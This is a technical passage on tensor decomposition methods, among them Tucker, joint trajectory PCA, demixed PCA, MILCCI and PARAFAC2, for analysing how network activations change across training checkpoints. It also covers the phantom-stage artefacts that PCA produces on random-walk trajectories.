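Tucker decomposition suits a tensor whose modes need different numbers of patterns. For activations recorded during training, the checkpoint mode often needs the fewest, because many circuits can share a few learning curves. An extreme case is simultaneous emergence, where components share one learning curve and their CP factors are not unique. For two such components, Tucker with ranks $(2,1,2)$ returns one learning curve, a plane of neuron directions and a plane of condition patterns, which is all that the data determine.

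A mode that is already short may not need compressing. Tarasov and colleagues use the name Tucker-2 for a model that compresses two modes and leaves the third at full size. With 20 checkpoints, one could keep a separate 10 × 10 matrix $H_t$ for each and plot how its entries change during training.

| Model of the 512 × 20 × 64 tensor | Numbers it stores |
|---|---|
| CP with 10 components | 5,960 |
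| Tucker with ranks (10, 5, 10) | 6,360 |
| Tucker-2 with 10 neuron and 10 condition vectors | 7,760 |
| PCA of the neuron unfolding with 10 directions | 17,920 |
| Tucker with ranks (30, 15, 30) | 31,080 |

The 6,360 numbers consist of 500 for the core and 5,120, 100 and 640 for the three sets of vectors. At low ranks, the extra flexibility over CP requires few additional numbers. But the core grows with the product of the ranks, and at ranks $(30,15,30)$ it has 13,500 numbers, too many to interpret individually.

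Another use is to compress the tensor before a CP fit. With ranks $(30,20,30)$, the core has 18,000 entries, 36 times fewer than the full tensor. One fits CP to the core and then multiplies the resulting factors by $W$, $A$ and $B$ to return to real neurons, checkpoints and conditions. If the basis vectors are orthonormal, the total squared error is exactly

$$\lVert X-\hat X\rVert^2=\big(\lVert X\rVert^2-\lVert G\rVert^2\big)+\lVert G-\hat G\rVert^2 ,$$

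where $\hat G$ is the CP model of the core and $\hat X$ is the same model after conversion. The bracket is what the compression discarded. In the toy case, CP on the dense core gives the first neuron factor as $(1.33, 0.49)$, and $1.33$ times the first neuron vector plus $0.49$ times the second is $(1,1,0)$, the true group.

However, compression removes directions with little variance, and a circuit that uses few neurons may lie in those directions. Non-negative CP also does not work on the core, because non-negative factors can have negative coordinates in the new basis. The higher-order SVD needs a complete tensor, so held-out entries require a different algorithm.

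### Evidence from hidden activations

In *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Quélennec and colleagues (2024) used the higher-order SVD to save memory when training networks on small devices, and their results give some idea of how many patterns a layer needs. Training requires the device to store each layer's activations until it computes the weight updates. They stored a truncated higher-order SVD of the activations instead, with modes for image, channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places), height and width. At every step, they kept just enough vectors per mode to retain a fixed share of the variance.

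In one test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned MCUNet, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image set. In the last four convolutional layers, the first 30% of the vectors in the image and channel modes captured more than 80% of the variance. The number of vectors needed tended to rise after each epoch, peak and then fall. They suggest that the variance starts out concentrated in a few components, spreads to others during training, and becomes concentrated again as the network learns to represent the data efficiently.

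Compressing the activations also had little effect on accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the last two layers of MCUNet on part of ImageNet, ordinary training reached 62.1% accuracy with 13.78 megabytes of stored activations. At the 80% threshold, an SVD of one unfolding reached 62.0% with 7.62 megabytes, and the higher-order SVD reached 61.7% with 0.48 megabytes. The higher-order SVD probably loses slightly more accuracy because it discards information in every mode.

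The rise and fall is only suggestive, because each of these tensors came from one batch of images at one moment and so had no checkpoint mode. The network had also finished its original training, and fine-tuning computed its weight updates from the compressed activations, which may have affected how training went. If the pattern holds more widely, an analyst should not choose the neuron rank from the final checkpoint alone, because representing the whole tensor takes at least as many neuron vectors as representing its most complex slice, which may come from the middle of training.

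A Tucker model of training also assumes that one set of basis vectors suits every checkpoint. Solgi, Zhang and Madinei (2026), in *Tucker Bottleneck Attention for Multi-Dimensional Sequence Modeling*, tested a similar assumption across inputs. They trained two vision transformers to predict video frames, one on videos of people moving and the other on driving scenes. In the trained models, each input produced a tensor of hidden activations indexed by frame, row, column and hidden dimension.

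Solgi and colleagues fitted one set of basis vectors to 128 training samples and reused it unchanged on 128 new samples, computing a separate core tensor for each. The reconstruction error was nearly as low as with vectors fitted separately to each new sample, at all three layers they show. The gap was slightly larger for the driving scenes, which are more varied. Random orthonormal vectors served as a control. The decomposition reduced the frame, row and column dimensions but kept the hidden dimension at full size, so the finding mainly concerns shared patterns over space and time, not shared groups of neurons.

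Neither experiment shows that a subspace stays the same from one checkpoint to the next, but Solgi and colleagues' design would also work for testing this. One could fit the neuron and condition vectors to half the checkpoints, project the other checkpoints onto them, and compare the error with that of random vectors and that of vectors fitted to each held-out checkpoint. If the error were much larger than with the vectors fitted to each held-out checkpoint, it would mean that the network moved into new directions during training.

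### Joint trajectory PCA

The simplest variant of Tucker decomposition, which Tarasov and colleagues call Tucker-1, compresses only one mode. It is the same as a truncated SVD of one unfolding, or PCA if the data are centred first. When applied to the checkpoint unfolding, it treats each checkpoint as a point with 32,768 coordinates, one for each neuron-condition pair. Plotting these points along the first two principal components gives a trajectory through training.

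Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used this method to compare the training runs of 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters. Each network learned to predict $y_k$ in sequences of 16 examples $(x_k,y_k)$, where $x_k$ has eight coordinates and $y_k$ is $\theta^Tx_k$ plus noise. The vector $\theta$ is the hidden "task", which the network has to infer from examples earlier in the sequence. The runs differed only in the number $M$ of tasks that appeared in training, from 1 to 32,768, plus one run with unlimited tasks.

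This problem has two known ideal strategies. A network can memorise the $M$ tasks and work out which of them fits the examples, or it can use ridge regression, which estimates $\theta$ from the examples alone and therefore works on new tasks too. Memorising is always at least as accurate on the training tasks, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

Carroll and colleagues saved 2,203 checkpoints over 150,000 steps of each run, using a mixture of even and logarithmic spacing. They ran every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences, generated from a task that all the training sets included. With 16 predictions per sequence, each checkpoint produced a row of 8,192 numbers. They stacked the rows from all 24 runs into one matrix and applied PCA to it, a method they call joint trajectory PCA. This gives all runs the same axes, so their paths can be compared. Because the rows contain the models' predictions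 rather than hidden activations, the method describes behaviour and cannot identify the neurons involved.

The first two principal components accounted for 27.5% of the variance. The first followed each model's loss on the test task, and the second was related to the difference between memorising and ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues fitted the PCA without the two ideal strategies, then projected them into the plane as landmarks.

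With few tasks, the paths went straight to the memorising solution. With 362 tasks or more, they went to ridge regression and stayed there. With about 16 to 128 tasks, the paths first bent towards ridge regression and then turned away to memorising, and the bend grew with the number of tasks. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge. The loss on new tasks also fell towards that of ridge regression before rising again. It reached its minimum at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two solutions.

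They attribute this to training favouring the simpler solution, ridge regression, at first and the more accurate one later. Estimates of the models' complexity mostly agreed with this, although the memorising models' estimated complexity unexpectedly stopped rising when there were more than 32 tasks.

### Sine waves that look like stages

A bend in a PCA plot is weak evidence by itself, because data with no stages at all can produce one. Suppose that the activations take a random step between each checkpoint and the next, independent of every earlier step. In a space with many more dimensions than there are checkpoints, independent steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another. The inner product of the positions at two checkpoints therefore depends only on the steps they have in common, and is proportional to the earlier of the two times. If time runs from 0 to 1, PCA looks for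 curves $f$ that satisfy

$$\int_0^1\min(t,t')\,f(t')\,dt'=\lambda f(t)+\text{constant},$$

where the constant comes from centring. Differentiating twice gives $\lambda f''=-f$, and the slope of $f$ must be zero at both ends. The solutions are cosines, with their variances:

$$f_k(t)=\cos(\pi k t),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{\pi^2k^2},\qquad \text{share of variance}=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

In a long, high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved this in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* and confirmed it with a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

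The first cosine changes steadily from start to finish, so it looks like progress. The second goes down and comes back up. Because $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola that turns exactly halfway through. Although every step was random, an analyst could easily describe the curve as an early stage, a transition and a late stage.

Real training can come close to this. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein followed the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, over 150,000 steps. The variances of the principal components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift, which adds to the first component and leaves the rest unchanged. A linear classifier behaved more like a random walk that is pulled towards a minimum more strongly the further it is from it, and its variance became more evenly spread by the middle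 of training. Both results are for weights, but activations are likely to show the same artefact. Small changes in the weights change the activations almost linearly, and the theorem covers steps from any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, provided they vary in many more directions than there are steps.

PCA can also produce oscillations from data with no randomness. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", which appear when PCA is applied to signals that are smooth or that are shifted copies of one another. Learning curves are often both. If each of many neurons in a network switches on once and stays on, at times spread evenly over training, the number of neurons that are on at both of two checkpoints is again proportional to the earlier time. PCA therefore returns exactly the same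 cosines as for the random walk, so it can't be used to distinguish a long series of real events from aimless drift.

The same problem affects the checkpoint vectors of a Tucker decomposition, because they come from an SVD of the checkpoint unfolding. Orthogonality is part of the cause, since if the first vector is positive throughout, the second has to change sign somewhere, as it did in the toy tensor. CP does not require orthogonal factors, so it need not produce oscillations. But a CP model of random drift will still have slowly changing checkpoint factors that one could mistake for learning curves.

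### Testing for the artefact

A few checks can help to separate a real stage from a phantom one:

- **Change the window.** The cosines stretch to fit whatever period the analyst chooses. With evenly spaced checkpoints over 150,000 steps, a phantom turning point lies near step 75,000. If one repeats the PCA on the first 100,000 steps, it moves to about step 50,000, whereas a real event should stay where it was.
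- **Simulate drift.** Compute the change in activations between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, multiply each change by +1 or −1 at random, and add them up again. This keeps the size and spacing of the steps but removes any consistent direction. If 1,000 such paths turn at about the same place as the real one, the turn is no evidence of a stage. When neighbouring steps point in similar directions, it is better to flip them in blocks, so that the simulated paths are as smooth as the real one.
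- **Look for independent evidence.** A stage should also be visible in a measurement that did not go into the PCA, such as the loss on different data.

A path that doesn't stand out from simulated drift may still contain real events, as in the example of neurons switching on one by one. Checkpoint spacing also affects the plots. Carroll and colleagues got similar plots from logarithmic spacing and their mixed spacing, but noticeably different ones from even spacing alone.

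They discuss the artefact themselves and say they trust the bend only because it matches the loss on new tasks. This is good evidence, since that loss came from sequences not included in the PCA. The comparison between runs is also reassuring. Smoothness would tend to bend all the paths the same way, but some runs went directly to memorising and others passed close to ridge regression first, depending on the number of tasks. Even the low figure of 27.5% is more than drift would give. If 24 models had drifted equally far and independently from the same starting point, each would have moved in its own directions, and the first two principal components would have covered only about 7% of the variance.

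## Demixed PCA with training step as a variable

Unlike CP, Tucker decomposition and ordinary PCA, demixed PCA (dPCA) uses known labels for the conditions, such as whether a prompt has a plural subject. Kobak and colleagues applied it to brain recordings, with time within a trial as one of the variables. In a study of training, the checkpoint can replace time.

### How dPCA works

dPCA starts by splitting each neuron's activity into averages, as an analysis of variance does. With two variables, time $t$ and condition $c$, the split is

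$$x_{tc}=\bar x+\bar x_t+\bar x_c+\bar x_{tc},$$

where $\bar x$ is the neuron's overall mean and

$$\bar x_t=\langle x_{tc}\rangle_c-\bar x,\qquad \bar x_c=\langle x_{tc}\rangle_t-\bar x,\qquad \bar x_{tc}=x_{tc}-\langle x_{tc}\rangle_c-\langle x_{tc}\rangle_t+\bar x .$$

Angle brackets mean an average over the variable in the subscript. The marginalisations are $\bar x_t$, the time course that all conditions share; $\bar x_c$, each condition's average departure from the mean; and $\bar x_{tc}$, the interaction, which is whatever the other two leave unexplained. If there are several trials per condition, each trial's departure from its condition's average counts as noise.

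Every marginalisation averages to zero over each variable it depends on, so the marginalisations are uncorrelated with one another and their variances add up to the neuron's total variance. This is true only of balanced designs. In an example from Kobak and colleagues, two neurons are uncorrelated when all four conditions have ten data points, but their correlation rises to 0.8 when two of the conditions have 100.

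The next step is to find neuron directions for each marginalisation. Let $X$ hold the centred activity, with one row per neuron and one column per data point, and let $X_\phi$ be a matrix of the same size that contains only marginalisation $\phi$. For each $\phi$, dPCA minimises

$$\lVert X_\phi-F_\phi D_\phi X\rVert^2=\lVert X_\phi-F_\phi D_\phi X_\phi\rVert^2+\lVert F_\phi D_\phi (X-X_\phi)\rVert^2 .$$

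The decoder $D_\phi$ computes a few component values from the full activity, and the encoder $F_\phi$ turns them back into activity of all the neurons. On the right-hand side, the first term is the variance of $\phi$ that the components miss, and the second is variance from other sources that leaks into them.

PCA uses the same directions for decoding and encoding, but dPCA needs separate ones because the time and stimulus directions may not be orthogonal. When they aren't, projecting the activity onto the stimulus direction also picks up some of the time course. A decoder orthogonal to the time direction avoids this, while the encoder can still point along the true stimulus direction.

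The problem is a regression with a limit on the rank of the coefficient matrix, called reduced-rank regression, and it has an exact solution:

1. Compute the ridge regression matrix $A=X_\phi X^T(XX^T+\mu I)^{-1}$, where $\mu$ penalises large coefficients.
2. Apply PCA to $AX$ and keep the leading directions as the columns of $U$.
3. Set $F_\phi=U$ and $D_\phi=U^TA$.

Unlike CP, this needs no random starts, and the leading components stay the same however many one keeps.

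Kobak and colleagues chose $\mu$ by cross-validation. For each neuron and condition, they held out one random trial, fitted dPCA to the averages of the rest, and measured how well the held-out trials predicted those averages. They repeated this with ten random splits. The best penalty was only slightly better than no penalty, which they attributed to how they had estimated the noise. Most of their neurons came from different sessions, so they could not measure how noise was correlated between neurons.

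### Four sets of brain recordings

The study reanalysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and the orbitofrontal cortex of rats.

| Task | Neurons | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys compare the frequencies of two vibrations | 832 | 12 |
| Monkeys judge whether two squares appeared in the same place | 956 | 10 |
| Rats choose a water port according to an odour | 437 | 4 |
| Rats do the same with mixtures of two odours | 214 | 8 |

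In the vibration task, the first six ordinary principal components explained 69% of the variance, but they mixed stimulus, decision and time. Two older methods that used the labels each gave one component for the stimulus and one for the decision, which together explained only 22% or 23% of the variance. dPCA explained almost as much variance as PCA with the same number of components and separated the variables much better. Kobak and colleagues measured the separation with a demixing index, the largest share of a component's variance that comes from a single marginalisation. It averaged 0.98 for the first 15 dPCA components, 0.76 for the first 15 principal components and 0.55 for single neurons.

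Across the four datasets, 65–90% of the signal variance (the variance left after subtracting estimated noise) came from activity that was the same in every condition. An earlier version of the study, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014), reported about 90% for the vibration task. The activity that distinguishes conditions can therefore be a small part of the total, and an analysis that ranks directions by total variance may miss it.

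Each component involved the whole population, with weights centred on zero, and a clustering algorithm found a single cluster of neurons in every dataset, so the components did not correspond to separate groups of neurons. A dPCA encoder is best understood as a direction in neuron space, and using it to identify which neurons belong to a circuit would need further evidence.

The interaction terms depended heavily on which variables were used as labels. A rat received water if its choice matched the odour, so the interaction of odour and choice was a response to reward. In the task with two squares, the interaction of the first square's location and the match label corresponded to the second square's location. Similarly, a network unit that detects whether the subject and the intervening noun differ in grammatical number would appear in the interaction of the subject's number and the noun's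 number, even though it responds to a single property.

One comparison in the study concerned learning. Kobak and colleagues separately analysed recordings from before the monkeys had learned the task with two squares, when they saw the same squares but did not have to respond. They found a similar leading stimulus component, but the decision and memory components appeared only after extensive training. Separate analyses let one compare components before and after training, but not follow a single component as it develops.

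### Replacing time with checkpoint

If $t$ is the checkpoint, the checkpoint marginalisation is drift common to all inputs, the condition marginalisation is selectivity averaged over training, and the interaction is selectivity that changes with training. Newly formed circuits may appear in the first two marginalisations as well as in the interaction.

Neuron 1 of the toy tensor is a simple test case. It is silent at checkpoint 1, and from checkpoint 2 onwards it outputs 1 when $s=1$ and 0 when $s=0$. Its overall mean is $\tfrac13$.

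| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity when $s=1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Activity when $s=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Checkpoint term | $-\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac16$ | $\tfrac16$ | 25% |
| Condition term when $s=1$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ | 50% |
| Interaction when $s=1$ | $-\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac16$ | $\tfrac16$ | 25% |

When $s=0$, the condition and interaction terms have the opposite signs. The mean squares of the three terms are $\tfrac1{18}$, $\tfrac19$ and $\tfrac1{18}$, which add up to the neuron's variance of $\tfrac29$.

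The only change in this neuron was that it began to respond to $s$. The split nevertheless assigns a quarter of the variance to "drift common to all inputs", although the response to inputs with $s=0$ never changed. It assigns half of the variance to a condition term that is already present at checkpoint 1, when the neuron was silent.

The same thing happens to any CP component. Write $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the means of its checkpoint and condition factors. Then

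$$a_tb_c=\bar a\bar b+\bar b\,(a_t-\bar a)+\bar a\,(b_c-\bar b)+(a_t-\bar a)(b_c-\bar b).$$

After the mean come the checkpoint term, the condition term and the interaction. If $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the variances of the two factors, the variances of these terms are in the ratio

$$\bar b^2V_a\;:\;\bar a^2V_b\;:\;V_aV_b .$$

The interaction therefore has $V_a/\bar a^2$ times as much variance as the condition term, and this ratio depends only on the learning curve. For a feature that switches on once and is present in a fraction $p$ of the checkpoints, the ratio is $(1-p)/p$, so it measures how late the feature appears in the checkpoint schedule. A feature that switches on between steps 512 and 1,000 of Pythia, as induction mostly does, is present in 143 of the 154 public checkpoints, and its interaction has 8% as much variance as its condition term. If the analyst keeps only step 0, the powers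 of two up to 512, and then steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000, the feature is present in 8 of 19 checkpoints, and the interaction has 138% as much variance as the condition term for the same network.

dPCA cannot separate these terms, because all three have the component's neuron factor $w$ as their direction. A decoder $d$ turns the component's activity into $(d\cdot w)\,a_tb_c$, so changing $d$ only rescales the signal. If neurons 1 and 2 had only this one component, unregularised dPCA would return the same centred signal three times, multiplied by 0.25 for the checkpoint term, 0.5 for the condition term and 0.25 for the interaction. Kobak and colleagues warn that dPCA fails when the main directions of two marginalisations overlap completely, and an emerging feature always produces this overlap.

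*Nonlinear demixed component analysis for neural population data* (2018) describes the kind of data that suits dPCA best. In its simulation, activity moves along a straight line over time, and the stimulus shifts the whole line in a nearly perpendicular direction, so the effects of time and stimulus add. When a circuit emerges during training, the effects of training step and input multiply instead, because the input makes no difference until the circuit exists.

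The condition and interaction terms should therefore usually be pooled:

$$\bar x_c+\bar x_{tc}=x_{tc}-\langle x_{tc}\rangle_c .$$

For a single component, this pooled term is $w\,a_t(b_c-\bar b)$, which preserves the learning curve. Subtracting each neuron's mean over conditions at each checkpoint, the centring recommended for CP, leaves the same term. Kobak and colleagues likewise combine the stimulus term with the stimulus–time interaction, and the decision term with the decision–time interaction, because they expect every neural component to change with time. Bayones and colleagues group the terms in the same way in their review's equations.

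Even after pooling, the checkpoint term includes variance from selective units. Neuron 1 still has 25% of its variance in this term, because when a unit begins to respond to half the prompts, its average response over all prompts also rises. A large checkpoint term in a real layer could come from growing norms, or from many selective units whose responses are mostly positive.

The number of neuron directions in the pooled term can still be informative. For a variable with two values, the difference between the average activity for each value at each checkpoint determines the pooled term. If this difference grows without changing direction, one component describes it. Several substantial components mean that the network represented the variable along different neuron directions at different points in training.

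### What labels add compared with CP

Suppose the analyst labels both $s$ and $u$ in the toy tensor and pools each with its checkpoint interaction. The $s$ term then accounts for 43% of the variance, the $u$ term for 21% and the checkpoint term for 36%. The interaction between $s$ and $u$ is zero. The encoder for $s$ is proportional to $(1,1,0)$ and the encoder for $u$ to $(0,1,1)$, which are the true neuron groups.

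The decoded components are less cleanly separated. Only 77% of the variance of the decoded $s$ component comes from $s$, and most of the rest comes from the checkpoint term. The activity has only two independent directions, and the checkpoint term varies along both, so no decoder can exclude it completely. If the analyst first subtracts the mean over conditions at each checkpoint and analyses the drift separately, both decoders separate the variables perfectly.

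If both components had emerged together, the CP factors would not be unique, but dPCA would return the same encoders as before. This helps in studying abrupt changes in training, but the advantage comes entirely from the labels. dPCA would give $(1,1,0)$ for $s$ even if the network used the alternative pair of components that fits the same activations, because that vector is the effect of changing $s$ while $u$ stays fixed. The analyst chooses which variables matter and cannot confirm from the activations that the choice was right.

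dPCA also cannot discover a variable that nobody labelled. If the analyst labels only $u$ and averages over $s$, component 1 contributes $\tfrac12 w_1a_{t1}$ to every condition, where $w_1$ and $a_{t1}$ are its neuron vector and its strength at checkpoint $t$. All of this goes into the checkpoint term. A circuit that responds to one kind of input then looks like drift common to all of them. Keeping the prompts separate, as repeated trials of each value of $u$, does not solve the problem, because dPCA then treats the response to $s$ as noise and the decoders try to suppress it. CP with one condition per prompt has no such blind spot, so it makes sense to run it first and use dPCA on the variables that its condition factors suggest.

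Within one marginalisation, dPCA orders orthogonal directions by variance, so the rotation problem returns. Suppose the conditions are the ten digits, and one circuit responds to even digits and another to large ones. Both are part of the digit term, and dPCA will generally return two mixtures of them. CP can separate the circuits if they emerge at different times. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality makes the later components of each variable hard to interpret. Some of these later components may also be artefacts of timing. If neurons follow the same curve with slightly different delays, PCA returns extra components that look like the curve's derivatives. Units of one circuit that switch on at slightly different checkpoints would have the same effect. These artefacts would add to the false oscillations that smooth training trajectories can produce.

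The method needs data for every combination of labels. In the study with odour mixtures, rats almost never made mistakes on pure odours, so Kobak and colleagues had to leave those odours out of the fit. Someone who controls a network's inputs rarely has this problem, although some combinations may be ungrammatical. The large number of combinations is harder to avoid. Five labelled variables give 32 marginalisations, even after each one is pooled with its checkpoint interaction. Kobak and colleagues found that satisfactory demixing required at least 100 neurons with three variables, including time, and they expect more variables to require more neurons.

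Like CP, dPCA does not use the order of the checkpoints. Bayones and colleagues describe methods, such as model-based targeted dimensionality reduction, that fit low-dimensional activity as a function of chosen variables, which can be continuous. Such a method could use the logarithm of the training step directly, but the analyst would have to assume a form for how activity depends on that variable.

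Regularisation matters more for networks than it did in the brain study. With 512 neurons, 20 checkpoints and four conditions, there are only 80 averaged data points, so $XX^T$ has no inverse and the plain regression has no unique solution. The 16 noun pairs per condition in the verb-agreement design can take the place of repeated trials. Because every neuron responds to every prompt, the analyst can also measure how the differences between noun pairs are correlated across neurons, which Kobak and colleagues could not do for noise. Cross-validation should hold out each noun pair at all checkpoints together, because neighbouring checkpoints are so similar.

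### Uses on artificial networks

No published study seems to apply dPCA to an artificial network with checkpoint as one of the variables. The closest use on language-model representations has a different time axis. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, asked 1,100 people to write out the story of Cinderella and a typical daily routine. They divided each text into short utterances and used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each one into a vector of 1,536 numbers.

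For dPCA, Nour and colleagues divided each narrative into ten equal stretches and averaged the vectors over participants, which gave ten time points for each of two conditions, routines and Cinderella stories. They separated the time course that both conditions shared from everything specific to one condition, pooling the effect of condition with its interaction with time. The leading shared direction explained more variance than it did after they shuffled the order of the routines relative to the Cinderella stories.

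Nour and colleagues' test on new data is more convincing. They projected segments of 10,000 short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 onto the shared direction, then trained a classifier to tell whether each segment came from the first or second half of its story. The classifier was right 62.9% of the time, significantly more often than with random directions. With the direction specific to one kind of narrative, it was right 53.8% of the time, which was not significant. So dPCA found a direction in language-model embeddings that carries over to other texts, although the effect is modest. The embedding model never changed, so the test doesn't show how representations develop during training. But the same test could be used on checkpoints, by fitting the decoder for subject number on one set of sentences and checking whether its learning curve looks the same on sentences with different words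 and structure.

Studies that compare checkpoints use simpler summaries. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) runs a separate PCA for each checkpoint, task and random seed, and counts how many components explain 95% of the variance. The count shows whether activity becomes more or less complex, but two checkpoints with the same count could use completely different directions in neuron space.

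*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) compares the states of a recurrent network, trained on 18 cognitive tasks one after another, between checkpoints and between time points within a trial. When earlier tasks were replayed during training, performance was stable but the internal states kept changing. With ordinary sequential training, states from distant checkpoints were almost uncorrelated, and the network forgot most earlier tasks. dPCA with checkpoint, task and time as variables could separate the change under replay into a shift common to all tasks, which need not affect the differences between them, and a change in selectivity.

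### Label-guided components that can change

Mudrik, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Integration of Labels across Categories for Component Identification (MILCCI)*, introduce a method that falls between unsupervised decomposition and dPCA. MILCCI uses labels and lets a component's neuron weights change with them. For example, a brain network might include a few extra neurons when a task is hard. CP would have to use the same weights for easy and hard trials, and separate decompositions would not show that the two versions are the same network.

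MILCCI assigns a few components to each label category, such as task difficulty or choice. Each component has a separate version for every value of its category. The model for trial $m$ is

$$Y^{(m)}\approx\sum_k A^{(k)}_{\ell_k(m)}\,\Phi^{(m)}_k ,$$

where $Y^{(m)}$ holds the activity of each neuron over time, $\ell_k(m)$ is the trial's value for category $k$, $A^{(k)}$ holds the neuron weights for that value, and $\Phi^{(m)}_k$ holds the components' time courses. The fit penalises non-zero weights, so each component involves few neurons, and it penalises differences between versions of the same component. For an ordered label, the penalty is stronger between neighbouring values. The time courses are free to differ from trial to trial, even between trials with identical labels.

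For activations recorded during training, one trial could be one class of prompts at one checkpoint, with token position replacing time. The checkpoint would be an ordered label, so a component's neuron weights could change gradually as the network trains. MILCCI should also tolerate missing combinations better than dPCA does, because it estimates each version of a component from all the trials that share one label value.

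Mudrik and colleagues tested MILCCI on artificial data with 80 channels, 250 trials, four true components and two labels, one with five values and one with two. They compared it with Tucker decomposition, CP, non-negative CP, SVD, slice tensor component analysis and SiBBlInGS, their earlier method, which handles only one kind of label. MILCCI's components were the most similar to the true ones. SiBBlInGS came close in correlation, but it blurred the time courses and could not attribute a change to a particular label.

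The comparison favours MILCCI because, in the artificial data, the components' weights shift with the labels and the time courses vary between trials, which a CP model cannot represent. The result shows that fixed weights hurt performance when the true weights change, but not that labels would help on data that CP already fits well. Mudrik and colleagues did not include dPCA in the comparison, so it is also unclear which label-guided method works better.

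Of the datasets Mudrik and colleagues analyse, recordings from a mouse making decisions come closest to a training run. The analysis covers 270 neurons over 1,011 trials of one session, with two components each for trial number, expected stimulus side and actual stimulus side, and two whose weights never change. Some components drifted over the session, which they suggest may reflect learning or attention. One of the components linked to trial number was active during the stimulus only when the mouse went on to choose correctly, although correctness was not among the labels. MILCCI, unlike dPCA, can therefore pick up an unlabelled variable. But a component's category only indicates which label can alter its neuron weights, so the analyst still has to work out what makes the component active.

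The evidence for gradual change in that session is limited because every trial has its own number. Each version of a trial-number component is therefore estimated from a single trial, and the penalty that keeps neighbouring versions similar could by itself make the changes look smooth. Checkpoints would be easier to handle, since all the prompts at a checkpoint would contribute to the same version. The analyst would still have to choose the strength of the penalty between neighbouring checkpoints. A penalty that is too strong hides a real reorganisation by keeping the weights nearly constant, while one that is too weak can let the versions drift until they no longer represent the same component.

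## When features change direction during training

A CP component can grow or shrink during training, but its neuron factor must point in the same direction throughout. Suppose instead that a feature always responds to the same inputs but moves from one neuron to another. Neuron 1 carries it at checkpoint 1, neurons 1 and 2 carry it equally at checkpoint 2, and neuron 2 carries it alone at checkpoint 3. The activity at checkpoint $t$ is $v_tb^T$, where $b$ is the feature's condition pattern and the directions $v_t$ are the columns of

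$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction has turned by 90 degrees. $M$ has rank 2, so CP needs two components, and both have the condition factor $b$. The condition matrix then has a k-rank of 1, so the decomposition cannot be unique. Here are two of the infinitely many exact fits:

| | Neuron factor | Checkpoint factor |
|---|---|---|
| Fit A, component 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
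| Fit A, component 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Fit B, component 1 | (1, 1) | (½, 1, ½) |
| Fit B, component 2 | (1, −1) | (½, 0, −½) |

Fit A looks like one circuit replacing another, while fit B looks like a circuit that strengthens and then fades, plus a contrast between the two neurons that reverses. Non-negative CP would return fit A because fit B contains negative numbers, but that doesn't make fit A the right description. A single feature that changes direction produces exactly the same tensor as two features that respond to the same inputs, one fading as the other grows. The activations determine only $b$ and the matrix $M$ as a whole, up to scale.

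A CP model with too few components can hide the turn. If a direction turns at a steady rate through an angle $\varphi$ (in radians) and keeps its strength, the best single component captures a share

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{\sin\varphi}{\varphi}\right)$$

of the feature's activity. This is 98% for a turn of 30 degrees and still 82% for 90 degrees. In the 90-degree case, the component's neuron factor lies halfway between the first and last directions. Its checkpoint factor rises by 41% and falls back again, although the feature's strength never changed. The checkpoint schedule can make the fit look even better. If a feature turned abruptly by 90 degrees between steps 512 and 1,000 of Pythia, a single component would miss only 7% of its activity over all 154 public checkpoints, because only 11 of them come before the turn.

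### PARAFAC2

PARAFAC2 lets the factors of one mode vary from slice to slice. Roald, Schenker and colleagues (2021), in *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes*, recommend it for patterns that evolve, which CP cannot describe. With neurons as the evolving mode, the model is

$$X_t\approx W_t\,\mathrm{diag}(a_{t1},\dots,a_{tR})\,B^T,\qquad W_t^TW_t=\Phi\ \text{ for every checkpoint } t .$$

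PARAFAC2 gives each checkpoint its own neuron factors $W_t$ but keeps the condition factors $B$ and the matrix $\Phi$ of inner products between neuron factors fixed across checkpoints. The neuron factors can therefore rotate together, but their lengths and the angles between them cannot change. With one component, the constraint fixes only the length, so PARAFAC2 describes the moving feature above exactly, with $a_t$ capturing its change in strength.

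The constraint is what makes the model identifiable. Roald and colleagues point out that without it, PARAFAC2 would be an ordinary matrix factorisation of the stacked slices, with the usual rotation problem. With it, the components are unique if there are enough slices. To see how the data pin down $B$, multiply each slice by its own transpose:

$$X_t^TX_t\approx B\,\mathrm{diag}(a_t)\,\Phi\,\mathrm{diag}(a_t)\,B^T .$$

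The changing neuron factors drop out, leaving one table of similarities between conditions for each checkpoint. The same $B$ and $\Phi$ must fit every table, and only the strengths can vary between checkpoints.

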